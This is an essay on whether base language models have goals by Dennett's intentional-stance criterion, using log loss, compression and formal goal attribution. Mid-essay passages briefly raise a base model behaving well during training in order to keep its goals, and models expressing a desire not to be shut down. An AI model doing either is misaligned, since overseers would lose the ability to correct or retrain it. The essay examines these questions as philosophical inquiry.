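# The intentional stance applied to base language models

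## Base language models and Dennett's three stances

A base language model is a neural network trained to predict text and given no further training. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to predict what the system does. A goal here is an outcome that someone describes the system as desiring. The question is whether a network that has learned only to predict text already has goals, and whether it would count as having them by Dennett's criterion.

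The question concerns base models, which few people outside the field have used. The chat assistants most people know are base models with substantial further training, and an argument about one often does not hold for the other.

### How developers make and use a base model

Pretraining produces a base model. The network receives the beginning of a document, such as a novel, news article, piece of code or forum thread, and learns to predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term "base model" only for a network that has gone through pretraining and no later training.

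Software first cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character, including punctuation (Shanahan 2022, *Talking About Large Language Models*). Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. A decent model puts most of the probability on "little" after "Twinkle twinkle", and on "Neil" after "The first person to walk on the Moon was".

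Training also needs a measure of how good each prediction was, and the usual measure is log loss (other names for it are cross-entropy loss and log-perplexity). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm of that number. Do the same for every other token the model had to predict, then average the results. For *n* predicted tokens:

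$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(t_i \mid \text{all tokens before } t_i)$$

Suppose that each word is one token, and that the model gives "really" a probability of 0.2 after "I", "like" a probability of 0.5 after "I really", and "chocolate" a probability of 0.1 after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and the log loss is their average, about 1.53. If more training raised the probability of "chocolate" to 0.4, its negative logarithm would fall to 0.92 and the log loss to about 1.07. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. *MicroGPT Visualized*, an online teaching guide, builds a toy model with a vocabulary of 27 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over those tokens would score ln 27, or about 3.30, on any text.

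The formula uses only the probability the model gave to the token that came next, regardless of whether the text is true or useful. If a document continues with a false statement, the model scores best by having given that statement a high probability. If "chocolate" follows "I really like" in one document out of ten, the model scores best over many documents by giving it a probability of 0.1, and would score worse by giving it 0.9.

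Pretraining lowers this number by changing the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers of which large models have many billions. For each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch. Developers then check the result on text they kept out of the training data.

Base models are still getting better at prediction, and lately much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log loss of 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from those figures that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity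 and Intelligence* that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that the field's many other techniques mostly harness the resulting intelligence. On that view, whatever is true of base models underlies everything that developers build from them.

A trained base model outputs a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end of the input, feeds the longer input back to the network and repeats. *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, a programming tutorial, illustrates a single step with the input "not all heroes wear", for which the most probable next token is "capes". Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. The common alternative is sampling, where the program draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.1 is drawn about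 one time in ten. The resulting text is called a completion of the prompt.

Because a base model's completions are sampled, the same prompt can yield a different completion on each run. A good prediction of the model's behaviour therefore has to cover the range of possible completions and how often each kind occurs. A single transcript, however striking, is weak evidence about the model.

The model's input also changes between pretraining and sampling. In pretraining, each next token comes from the document, whatever the model predicted. In sampling, the program draws each token from the model's predictions and adds it to the input, so the model continues a text that it partly produced.

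### Base models and assistants

Marks and colleagues print a short story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months. In the model's completion, David protects his own ambitions by writing a lukewarm reference. The base model continued the narration rather than commenting on the story or offering help with it, because narration is what usually follows the opening of a story.

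A base model also treats a question as text to continue, which surprises people who are used to assistants. The answer to "What country is to the south of Rwanda?" is Burundi, but as Shanahan points out, a question followed directly by its answer may not be a very likely sequence of text. Many documents contain such questions in a quiz or geography test, where the next line is another question. A base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Chad?" and then more questions.

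A base model is more likely to answer a question when the text is laid out in a form where answers normally appear. Shanahan's example is a script in which one named speaker asks and another replies. People used this method early on to get a base model to act as an assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 prompt by Amanda Askell and others that opened with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. The user's request went at the end, and the model completed the assistant's next turn. The prompt made helpful replies the most likely continuation without changing the network.

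In post-training, developers use many dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the network's parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers prefer. This usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a procedure scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The post-trained model answers most prompts as one recognisable speaker.

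A base model has no fixed speaker. It will continue a physics lecture as the physicist and a fraudulent email as the fraudster, and whether the goals expressed belong to the model or only to these characters is a separate problem. When someone asks an assistant what it wants, the reply comes from a character that post-training has shaped. A base model given the same question produces whatever the surrounding text makes likely, which could be a robot's threat or a teenager's list of birthday presents, so asking it will not settle whether it has goals.

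Whether a base model has goals matters to AI safety because reinforcement learning starts from a base model. If the base model has none, any goals in the finished system came from later training, and developers know to look there for the fault. If it already has goals, it might behave well during later training in order to keep them. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks this unlikely. He had earlier given a 5 to 10% chance that scaling up pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment, and he has since cut that to 1 to 5% because purely predictive training has continued to produce predictors and not agents. Pretraining can still affect a model's later behaviour without giving it goals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models which saw extra text portraying AI favourably during pretraining behaved better after post-training than models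 that had only the post-training. Such a tendency falls well short of a desire, but it shows that later training need not erase the effects of pretraining.

### The physical, design and intentional stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do.

The physical stance predicts a system's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. A person who expects a thin branch to snap under heavy snow is using the physical stance. In principle it works on everything, but the calculation is infeasible for complex systems. People mostly use it for these systems when something isn't working, such as a computer that will not start because it is unplugged.

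From the design stance, one predicts that a system will do what it is for. Dennett's example is predicting that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin. The typist doesn't need to know about the levers inside, as long as the machine is in working order. Dennett also includes designs produced by evolution, as when a gardener expects heavy pruning to make a plant's foliage denser. For a neural network, the corresponding assumption is that it does what its training selected for.

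Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent. Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and a piece of cheese at another. Even people who have never studied mice know that it will go to the cheese. They attribute to the mouse beliefs about where the cat and the cheese are, along with desires to eat and to avoid danger, and then work out the sensible thing for it to do.

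Dennett used a chess computer to show that all three stances can apply to a single object. A repairman might trace its circuits, and a programmer might follow its program step by step. But by 1971, in Dennett's judgement, the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict in either way. A human opponent could better predict the computer's move by working out the most rational one, given the aim of winning, the rules and the position.

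Each stance above the physical makes prediction easier by adding an assumption that may be false. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine malfunctions. An intentional prediction also fails if the machine works as built but was designed so badly that it overlooks the best move. Dennett thought it a credit to the programmers of the day that such risky predictions came true often enough to be useful.

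In that paper Dennett claimed only that attributing beliefs and desires to the chess computer works for predicting its behavior, and he thought the predictions would be the same whether one called these states beliefs or something more cautious. Under the stronger criterion at issue for base models, a system *has* the beliefs and desires that its most predictive intentional interpretation attributes to it.

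From the physical stance, one would predict a base model's next token by calculating the electrical events in the chips that run it. From the design stance, one would expect the model to continue a prompt the way documents like the prompt usually go on, because it was trained on next-token prediction. From the intentional stance, one would attribute to the model a desire for some outcome and beliefs about its circumstances, and expect the tokens that a rational agent with that desire and those beliefs would choose.

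Writers draw the line between the physical and design stances in different places. *Making the "stance" explicit*, an essay that applies Dennett's scheme to AI systems, classifies an explanation in terms of which artificial neurons fired as a use of the physical stance, which it also calls the "structural" stance. Dennett's treatment of the chess computer suggests the opposite, because he counted following a program's instructions as a use of the design stance. The difference matters little for questions about goals, because the serious alternative to an intentional prediction of a base model is a prediction from its training, which both classifications put under the design stance.

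The same essay criticizes the common remark that GPT (OpenAI's series of language models) is "just a text predictor". "Text predictor" is a correct design-stance description, but "just" adds the claim that no other way of understanding the model is worthwhile, which needs its own support. Similarly, calling a chess computer just a device for printing legal moves leaves out that it can choose moves well enough to beat a person.

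Intentional language is also very easy to apply. In Shanahan's example, people say that a phone thinks it is in the car park without concluding much about the phone. We can say that a thermometer wants to track the temperature and believes that its current reading is wrong, but this takes longer than saying what a thermometer is for and doesn't help us predict anything more. So we learn very little about a base model from the fact that someone can describe it as wanting something. The description is justified only if it helps us predict completions that a person who knew only the model's training would get wrong, or could get right only with far more work.

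## What the criterion requires before a system has goals

Dennett set out the stronger criterion in *True Believers* (1981), ten years after his paper on the chess computer. He defined a true believer as "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy", and held that there is nothing more to having beliefs than that. By the same reasoning, a system has a goal if the most predictive interpretation of the whole system includes the matching desire.

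Dennett returned to the idea in *Real Patterns* (1991), which explains why predictive success should count as a sign of something real, and in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007), a chapter for an Oxford handbook on the philosophy of mind.

### Making an intentional prediction

Before predicting what a rational agent would do, one has to attribute to it the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.

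Dennett gives rules for what a system "ought" to believe and want, since otherwise people could attribute whatever suited them. The rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Someone who watched a friend load a gun believes that it is loaded, but probably has no belief about how many people in the room wear glasses, because that was of no interest, even though it was in plain view. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man in a bar wrongly believes that there is a snake on a stool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one. People's basic desires are for things like survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, and many of their other desires are for means to these. The interpreter starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers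 that estimate as mistakes turn up.

Suppose you leave a knight where a chess computer can take it, but taking it would lose the computer a rook a few moves later. To predict its move, you assume that it plays rationally. It has information about the rules and the position of every piece, so you attribute beliefs about those to it, along with the belief, which follows from them, that taking the knight will lose the rook. Its purpose is to win, so you attribute a desire for checkmate and, as a means to that, a desire to keep its stronger pieces. Because a rook is worth more than a knight, you predict that the computer will leave the knight alone.

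If the computer takes the knight anyway, the natural repair is to lower the estimate of how far ahead it can see. It should then fall for other traps of the same depth, and if it doesn't, the new interpretation is wrong too. Dennett pointed out in his 1971 paper that each lapse of rationality admitted in such a repair makes further predictions harder, because the predictor can no longer count on the system to draw sensible conclusions from its beliefs. After enough lapses, the predictor has given up the assumption of rationality and adopted the design stance.

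Few chess positions have one obviously best move, so the method usually narrows down the computer's likely moves without predicting the exact one. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are sensible. If there are 36 legal moves and the computer will choose one of the six sensible ones, an opponent who guesses among those six is right one time in six instead of one time in 36.

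### Conditions on the attribution

Dennett's criterion for whether a thing has goals is much more demanding than short summaries tend to suggest. They reduce it to whether it helps to talk as though the thing had goals.

The criterion requires many reliable predictions. Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, whose predictions come true by luck or because they are vague enough to fit almost anything. To show how many predictions the stance can produce, he imagines a US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like it has ever happened, yet anyone can predict dozens of the consequences: the President will confer with the cabinet, the Secretary will lose his duties during investigations, journalists will report it, and readers will write to the editor. A goal attributed to a base model would similarly have to help predict the model's output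 across recipes, court judgments and love letters, not only in one story where a robot threatens its maker.

The predictions do not have to be exact. Nobody can predict the precise words of a politician's speech, but an observer may be very confident that the politician will side with the unions. So an intentional interpretation of a base model does not have to predict the next token. It is enough to predict broader features of the completion, such as whether a letter will end by asking for money.

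The intentional stance must also supply predictive power that people could not feasibly get from another stance. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, treats this as part of a principle of parsimony that he finds in Dennett. A lectern does not qualify because we already knew that it would stay where it is, so attributing a "desire" to stay there adds nothing. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, contrasts this with an animal that looks for food in many different ways, set off by different sights and smells. Physiology is unlikely to reveal anything that unites these movements and sets them apart from the animal's other behavior. Attributing a desire for food does unite them, and it allows predictions that would otherwise be out of reach. A base model's goal would likewise have to group completions that nobody would have thought to group from knowing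 how developers trained the model.

The principle also requires that the content of an attributed belief or desire be no richer than the predictions need. People play chess for enjoyment, for the thrill of competition or to pass the time. Frankish argues that a chess computer has no needs that would give rise to any of these motives, so the most economical interpretation gives it only a desire to play chess. This condition is easy to violate when a system produces language. A diner who orders a two-egg mushroom omelet and half a bottle of white Burgundy gives excellent evidence of a very specific desire, which nobody could attribute to a creature without language. But Dennett warns that words are often more exact than the desires behind them, and he imagines a waiter who answers a request for baked beans by asking how many. All of a base model's behavior is text, so it is always tempting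 to attribute to the model every desire that the text expresses.

Finally, beliefs and desires come as a package. A man standing under a tree gives evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. His standing there is also evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes that the tree will shelter him. Asking him does not break the circle, because his answer is evidence only if he wants to tell the truth. In 1971 Dennett thought that three things hold the package in place: the system's needs, the regularities in its behavior and the assumption that evolution has designed it well. Base models have no need to eat or survive, and they came from training instead of evolution. That leaves their completions and their training as the only checks on an interpretation, and makes it easier to invent a desire to suit whatever the model has just written. (Whether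 one could attribute beliefs to a base model and leave out the desires is a further question.)

### Real patterns

One could accept all of these conditions and still ask why predictive success should make a goal real rather than a convenient fiction. Dennett answers with a frame of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, that shows five black bars separated by white ones. He printed six versions with different amounts of random noise, from almost none to enough to erase the bars completely.

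One can send such a frame by transmitting the color of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by sending the rule for the bars and then listing the exceptions. Under Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anybody has found that description.

Information theory shows how much shorter it can be. If noise has flipped a share *p* of the dots, an efficient code for the exceptions needs on average about

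$$900 \times \left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

bits, plus a few for the rule itself. That comes to about 73 bits when noise has flipped 1% of the dots, 422 at 10% and 730 at 25%. At 50% it is the full 900, so the rule saves nothing and the pattern has gone.

Often we are content to ignore the exceptions and say "bars, with 25% noise". This description is very short but sometimes wrong. Dennett thinks that talk of beliefs and desires is like this, and he defends the view with an example of two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each bet, and both can get rich. Scientists also accept some error in return for less work when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday calculations.

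The log loss used in pretraining measures compression as well as prediction. Divided by ln 2, it gives the number of bits per token that an ideal code built on the model's predictions would need. Dennett's test can therefore be applied to a base model's completions. A description of the model's goals picks out a real pattern if using it to encode the completions saves more bits than the description itself takes up.

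### Mild realism

Dennett called his position mild realism and compared beliefs to centers of gravity. Cutting an object open won't reveal its center of gravity, but the center has a definite location, and engineers have to account for it. He placed his position between those of Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland. Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, something like sentences in an inner language. Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better system of description and make talk of beliefs obsolete.

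In 1981 Dennett expected some version of Fodor's idea of inner sentences to prove correct. But he insisted that the claim that there is a pattern in what a creature does is separate from the claim that there is a matching pattern in its head, and that a person can doubt the second without doubting the first. On this view, a researcher who searched a base model's network and found no component that stores a goal would not have shown that the model has no goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the corresponding point about belief, that on the intentional-stance view an explicit internal representation may be sufficient for believing something but is not necessary.

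Suppose Jones and Brown bet on the behavior of a woman called Ella, using different accounts of what she believes and wants. Their predictions mostly agree. When they disagree, for example over whether she will order the steak or the lobster, each of them wins some of the bets, and neither can learn from the results how to improve. Dennett holds that there may then be no further fact about which account gives her real beliefs, which is an awkward consequence of his mild realism. Two different lists of goals might likewise predict a base model's completions equally well, and there would then be no fact about which list is correct.

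### The Martian predictors

In his 1971 paper, Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. This seems to imply that a person could have beliefs for one observer and none for another. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this point by imagining Martians who are such good physicists that they can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. The example raises the question of whether we would then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

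Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But they would not see that countless other movements, by him or another broker, would also have counted as ordering 500 shares and had the same effect on the market.

Dennett then imagined a Martian and a human competing to predict what happens after Mrs. Gardner answers the telephone. Both watch as she asks the caller whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating every turn and use of the brakes along the route. The human's success looks like magic to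 the Martian, because the human knew almost nothing about the events in between.

Whether an observer needs the intentional stance depends on the observer's abilities, and which patterns are worth following depends partly on the observer's interests. Neither affects how well the stance would work if someone adopted it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for AI safety researchers, agrees that the patterns are objective but concludes from Dennett's story about Martians that having intentions is partly relative to the observer. Dennett told the story to discourage that conclusion.

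With base models, we are close to the Martians' position, since anyone who has a network's parameters can calculate exactly what it will do. Dennett discussed a similar case, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It consists of a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a single rule, so a patient observer can predict the grid's whole future without error. In principle, one could build a chess computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer who recognized it as a chess computer could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of following every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. The chess player is still a pattern, even though the rule that produces it is simple and completely known.

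### The argument for base models

Applied to base models, the criterion yields the following argument.

1. A system has the beliefs and desires that its most predictive intentional interpretation gives it, provided that the conditions above hold.
2. Some attribution of goals to base models predicts their completions well.
3. No other stance predicts those completions as well at a feasible cost.

Therefore, base models have those goals.

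The conclusion follows only if the goals in premise 2 belong to the *best* intentional interpretation. If a different set of goals predicts the model's behavior better, the model has those goals instead.

Premise 1 is a philosophical claim, and no experiment on language models could establish it. It would be refuted by a convincing example of a system that plainly wants nothing even though intentional predictions fit it very well. A good argument for what Frankish calls a deep theory, on which beliefs and desires are internal states that a system uses in its reasoning, would also refute it. Some writers rely on weaker versions of the premise. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) says that the usefulness of attributing agency is at least good evidence of real agency, and with that premise the argument gives only good evidence that base models have goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a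 Deception Detector for AIs* says that a system has a mental state to the extent that attributing it predicts what the system does, so a base model could have a goal to a slight degree.

The evidence for premise 2 is better for beliefs than for goals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that highly capable models behave coherently enough for attributed beliefs to predict their behavior well, which was not necessarily true of early models. Frankish, who set out to be as generous as possible to chatbots, credits them with many beliefs but only one basic desire, to play a game of giving cooperative replies. Even that desire doesn't carry over to base models, which may well answer a quiz question with another quiz question.

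Premise 2 would be false if every proposed goal failed to predict behavior once people had to make their predictions in advance. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay in favor of using the stance on language models, notes that under certain prompts models express a desire not to be shut down. Suppose someone attributes this desire to a base model after it completes a story in which a robot begs for its life. The desire should also affect other completions, for example when the prompt is a maintenance log in which engineers plan to retire the server that runs the model. If the model continues the log and has the engineers retire the server, the prediction has failed. An interpretation no longer predicts anything if people have to invent a new excuse for every prompt, such as that the model didn't realize which server it was or that it was biding its time. *Difficulties with Evaluating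 a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that a change of context easily changes what a language model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, which is a reason to expect failures of this kind.

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* supports premise 3 by arguing that the best models' outputs are in practice indistinguishable from human ones, and that developers train a model to find solutions instead of programming them in. But premise 3 is comparative, and neither point shows that the design stance does worse. The design stance already lets us predict that a network trained on human writing will produce text that looks human. Frankish argues, more convincingly, that the design stance lets us predict that a chatbot will reply appropriately, but not what it will say. However, he is writing about chatbots rather than base models,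 and knowing the training text may help us predict some of what a model will say.

A fair test of premise 3 compares descriptions that a person can apply without running the model. A second copy of the model would predict the first one's range of completions perfectly and with little effort, but this would not refute the premise. By the same reasoning, a chess computer would have no goals whenever an identical computer was available to predict its moves. Like the Martians' calculations, the copy gives the right answers without identifying any pattern in them.

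The most likely rival to the intentional stance is the design stance. Premise 3 is false if a person who knows only how developers train base models, and on what kind of text, can predict completions as well as a person who attributes goals to the models, with no more work. The rival could also be something other than Dennett's three stances. *Making the "stance" explicit* gives the example of the shapes that large flocks of birds make in the air, which none of the three stances predicts well, and suggests that some AI behavior may also call for a fourth.

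## The objection that the criterion is too permissive

Critics of Dennett's criterion often object that too many things meet it. If a system has a goal whenever attributing that goal is the best way to predict the system's behavior, then thermostats may have goals, and perhaps everything else does too. If everything met the criterion, it would not distinguish base models from anything else.

Critics have called the criterion too permissive for three reasons. Some point out that simple devices fit an intentional description. Others argue that, with enough ingenuity, one can describe any behavior as the pursuit of some goal. A few go further and hold that behavior could never be enough to establish that a system has beliefs and desires, because a system might act exactly like a person who has them while having neither.

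We can test each complaint on a large base model and on a much cruder text generator, a table of how often each word follows another in some body of text. A program using the table looks up the last word, draws the next one in proportion to the counts, and repeats. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat", then "cat" and "mat" each follow "the" once, so the program would continue "the" with each of them half the time. Like a base model, it predicts the next word, but hardly anyone would think that it wants anything. If the table counted as having goals under the criterion, that would be a good reason to reject the criterion.

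### Thermostats and lecterns

Dennett raised this objection to his own view in *True Believers*. He admits that if a lectern that "wants" to stay at the center of the civilized world is an intentional system, then anything is. He excludes the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put and chose the desire to fit.

The thermostat is a harder case than the lectern. A householder who has no idea how a thermostat works can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" that the room is warm enough. Dennett also gives the example of advising gardeners in places with late spring storms to plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, so the way to protect a water pump is to offer the lightning a more obvious path. Dennett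 refuses to sort such cases into real believers and things we merely treat as believers, because he thinks the sorting would either never end or end in an arbitrary ruling.

The obvious reply is to compare the intentional stance with the design stance. The design-stance description "The switch opens at 20 degrees" predicts the thermostat's behavior as well as any talk of belief. But a householder may not know about the switch, and Dennett's reply to the Martian example was that an observer's knowledge makes no difference to how well the intentional stance would work. The stance would also work on the thermostat for an engineer who knows about the switch. So it seems Dennett must either let the observer's knowledge decide what has beliefs or accept that the thermostat has them.

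I think the best reply is to compare descriptions rather than the people who use them, with the test from *Real Patterns*. The thermostat fails this test no matter who is describing it, because its mechanical description is at least as short as the intentional one and makes fewer mistakes. Even clever Martian physicists could not produce a mechanical description of a human being that short.

Bennett's unity condition, which requires a desire to unify otherwise unrelated behavior, gives a similar result. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so attributing a desire for food adds nothing to the explanation. Thermostats work this way, and so does the word-pair table, since each of its rows is a rule for responding to a single word. The table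 may well print "I want to be free", but attributing that desire to it doesn't help predict the next word, which depends only on "free".

A large base model doesn't fail so easily, because no short list of stimuli and responses covers what it can do. For example, it can close a bracket that opened fifty words earlier, or have a detective name a murderer hinted at in the first chapter. But goals may not be what unifies these cases. The description "it continues the text as such texts usually go" also unifies them, and it belongs to the design stance.

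Bennett accepts that his condition makes intentionality a matter of degree, and adds that some things can still have none at all. Treating it as a matter of degree makes the thermostat less of a problem for the criterion, because "it has a goal to a minute degree" is easier to accept than "it has a goal". But we learn little about base models from this until someone measures the degree by comparing how well the stances predict the same completions.

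Dennett replies by letting the thermostat keep its goal but reducing the content we attribute to it. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Then he takes most of that back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. We can therefore attribute to it only a belief that some A is too F and a desire to make A less F.

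The content of the thermostat's states becomes more definite as the device gains connections to the world. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear so people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also learns to buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. By then it would be useless for controlling a train, and its states could hardly be about anything except the temperature of the room.

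The word-pair table is like the simple thermostat. The program stores each word as a number, and someone could relabel the numbers as musical notes and have it print melodies. A base model's tokens are also numbers, but the relations it has learned among them are so intricate that it is hard to think of anything besides human text that they would fit. The model also responds to changes in its surroundings. If the prompt switches to French, the model continues in French, whereas a table built from English has no entry for most French words. Still, the model is connected to the world only through text, and it has nothing like the enriched thermostat's eye or ability to buy fuel.

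This reply answers the objection about the thermostat, because it isn't absurd to attribute a desire with so little content. It gives less support for attributing goals to a base model. Rich connections help determine what a system's states are about, but a weather forecast can be about Winnipeg without expressing a desire for anything to happen there.

### A reward that every policy maximizes

One can also manufacture a goal for any system whatever. Call everything that a system has received and produced so far its history, *h*, and call the rule that determines its next action its policy, *π*. Suppose for now that the policy is deterministic, so that it picks exactly one action, *π(h)*, after each history. Define a reward for taking action *a* after history *h*:

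$$R_\pi(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

No policy can earn more than *T* over *T* steps, and the system's own policy earns exactly *T*, so it is optimal. The derivation assumed nothing about *π*, so it works for a chess champion, a thermostat and a lectern. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground, with a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does.

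Grace was describing an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had argued that sufficiently optimized agents will appear coherent. An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with. Agents that avoid such losses behave as if they maximize the expected value of some utility function, and many readers concluded that advanced AI would pursue goals. Shah objected that maximizing a utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because any behavior maximizes some utility function and not all behavior is goal-directed.

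The objection has held up well. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) finds Shah broadly correct, though its author later lost confidence in its definitions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. One proposed connection is that training that grades a system on later outcomes will eliminate strategies that go in circles, even if some strange utility function could justify them. This is a reasonable point about reinforcement learning, but it has little force for base models, because pretraining grades each prediction against a fixed document, not by its consequences.

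Shah's argument refutes an inference from optimality to goals. Dennett's criterion relies on prediction instead, and a reward function constructed to fit the system's behavior is very poor for prediction, because one must already know what the system will do in a new situation to specify the reward there. Attributing desires to the lectern has the same flaw, since the desire is derived from a prediction already made.

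The reward also fails the test of compression. Suppose a device gives one of two answers in each of 1,000 situations, with no pattern to them. Listing its answers takes 1,000 bits, and so does specifying the reward, because the reward contains the whole list. If the device always picked the larger of two numbers, "it wants the larger number" would replace the list with a few words. Requiring a goal to be shorter to describe than the behavior it explains therefore excludes the manufactured goal without any special rule against it.

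Requiring a goal to be an outcome rules out "doing whatever it does" only if the outcome must also have a description much shorter than the behavior. Otherwise, a critic can describe the resulting sequence of events as the outcome the system wanted. This reply to the objection therefore still depends on compression, though it looks simpler.

Text generators pick their words at random, so the natural extension is to give a reward of 1 for any word that the system had some chance of producing. The word-pair table would then get no reward for pairs that never occurred in its source text. But a base model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so every possible completion would get a reward of 1, even one that contained only the letter q. This method does give a base model a goal, but the goal doesn't favor any completion over any other.

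A commenter on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* raises a different worry about AI safety. Arguments that AI is dangerous often predict that a system will do something new and harmful after deployment because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If "pursuing a goal" means only that the intentional stance predicts the system reliably, we still need to know why the stance would keep working in new circumstances. A base model could meet the criterion on every prompt tried so far and leave us with little idea of what it would do on others, though this does not show that the criterion is false.

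### How many interpretations fit one system

Several researchers have tried to define mathematically when a system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) replaces Dennett's test of prediction with a test of consistency. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a task in which an agent receives clues about the hidden state of its surroundings and earns rewards that depend on that state and on its actions.

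An interpretation in their sense matches each internal state of a machine with a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states. It has to meet two conditions:

- When the machine receives an input and changes state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief.
- The machine's output must always be the best action for the task, given its current belief.

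Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 when the number is below 0.1188, and otherwise outputs 2. Biehl and Virgo interpret the number as the probability that the first of two hidden states is the true one. Suppose the number is 0, so that the machine is "certain" of the second hidden state. It outputs 1, receives input 1, and its number changes to 0.25. In the task, action 1 turns the second hidden state into the first half of the time, and input 1 then has a probability of 0.2 in the first state and 0.6 in the second. Bayes' rule gives

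$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.6}=0.25$$

which matches the machine's new number. The machine's surroundings need not resemble the task at all, and it never receives the rewards. Both exist only in the interpretation.

Consistency is a weak requirement because any deterministic machine, even a thermostat, can meet it. If the hidden states of the task are defined as the machine's own internal states, and the reward is chosen to favor whatever the machine does, then the machine "believes" that it is in whatever state it is in, updates this belief perfectly and always acts optimally.

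McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore a system's internals and consider only its behavior, meaning how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. They attribute to the system an imagined environment and a success signal that it may be unable to detect. The attribution is permissible if no other behavior would give a higher chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. They prove that every system has some permissible attribution, though it may be a trivial one, such as an environment where nothing the system does affects its chance of success.

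A stricter criterion would require a goal for which the system's behavior is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a goal exists exactly when the behavior is deterministic. For any deterministic system, the goal can be to succeed in an environment that gives it a 50% chance of success after each step, for as long as it does what it actually does, and no further chance after its first departure. The system is certain to succeed eventually because it never departs. A system that departed on the fourth step would have only three chances, and would succeed with a probability of 0.875.

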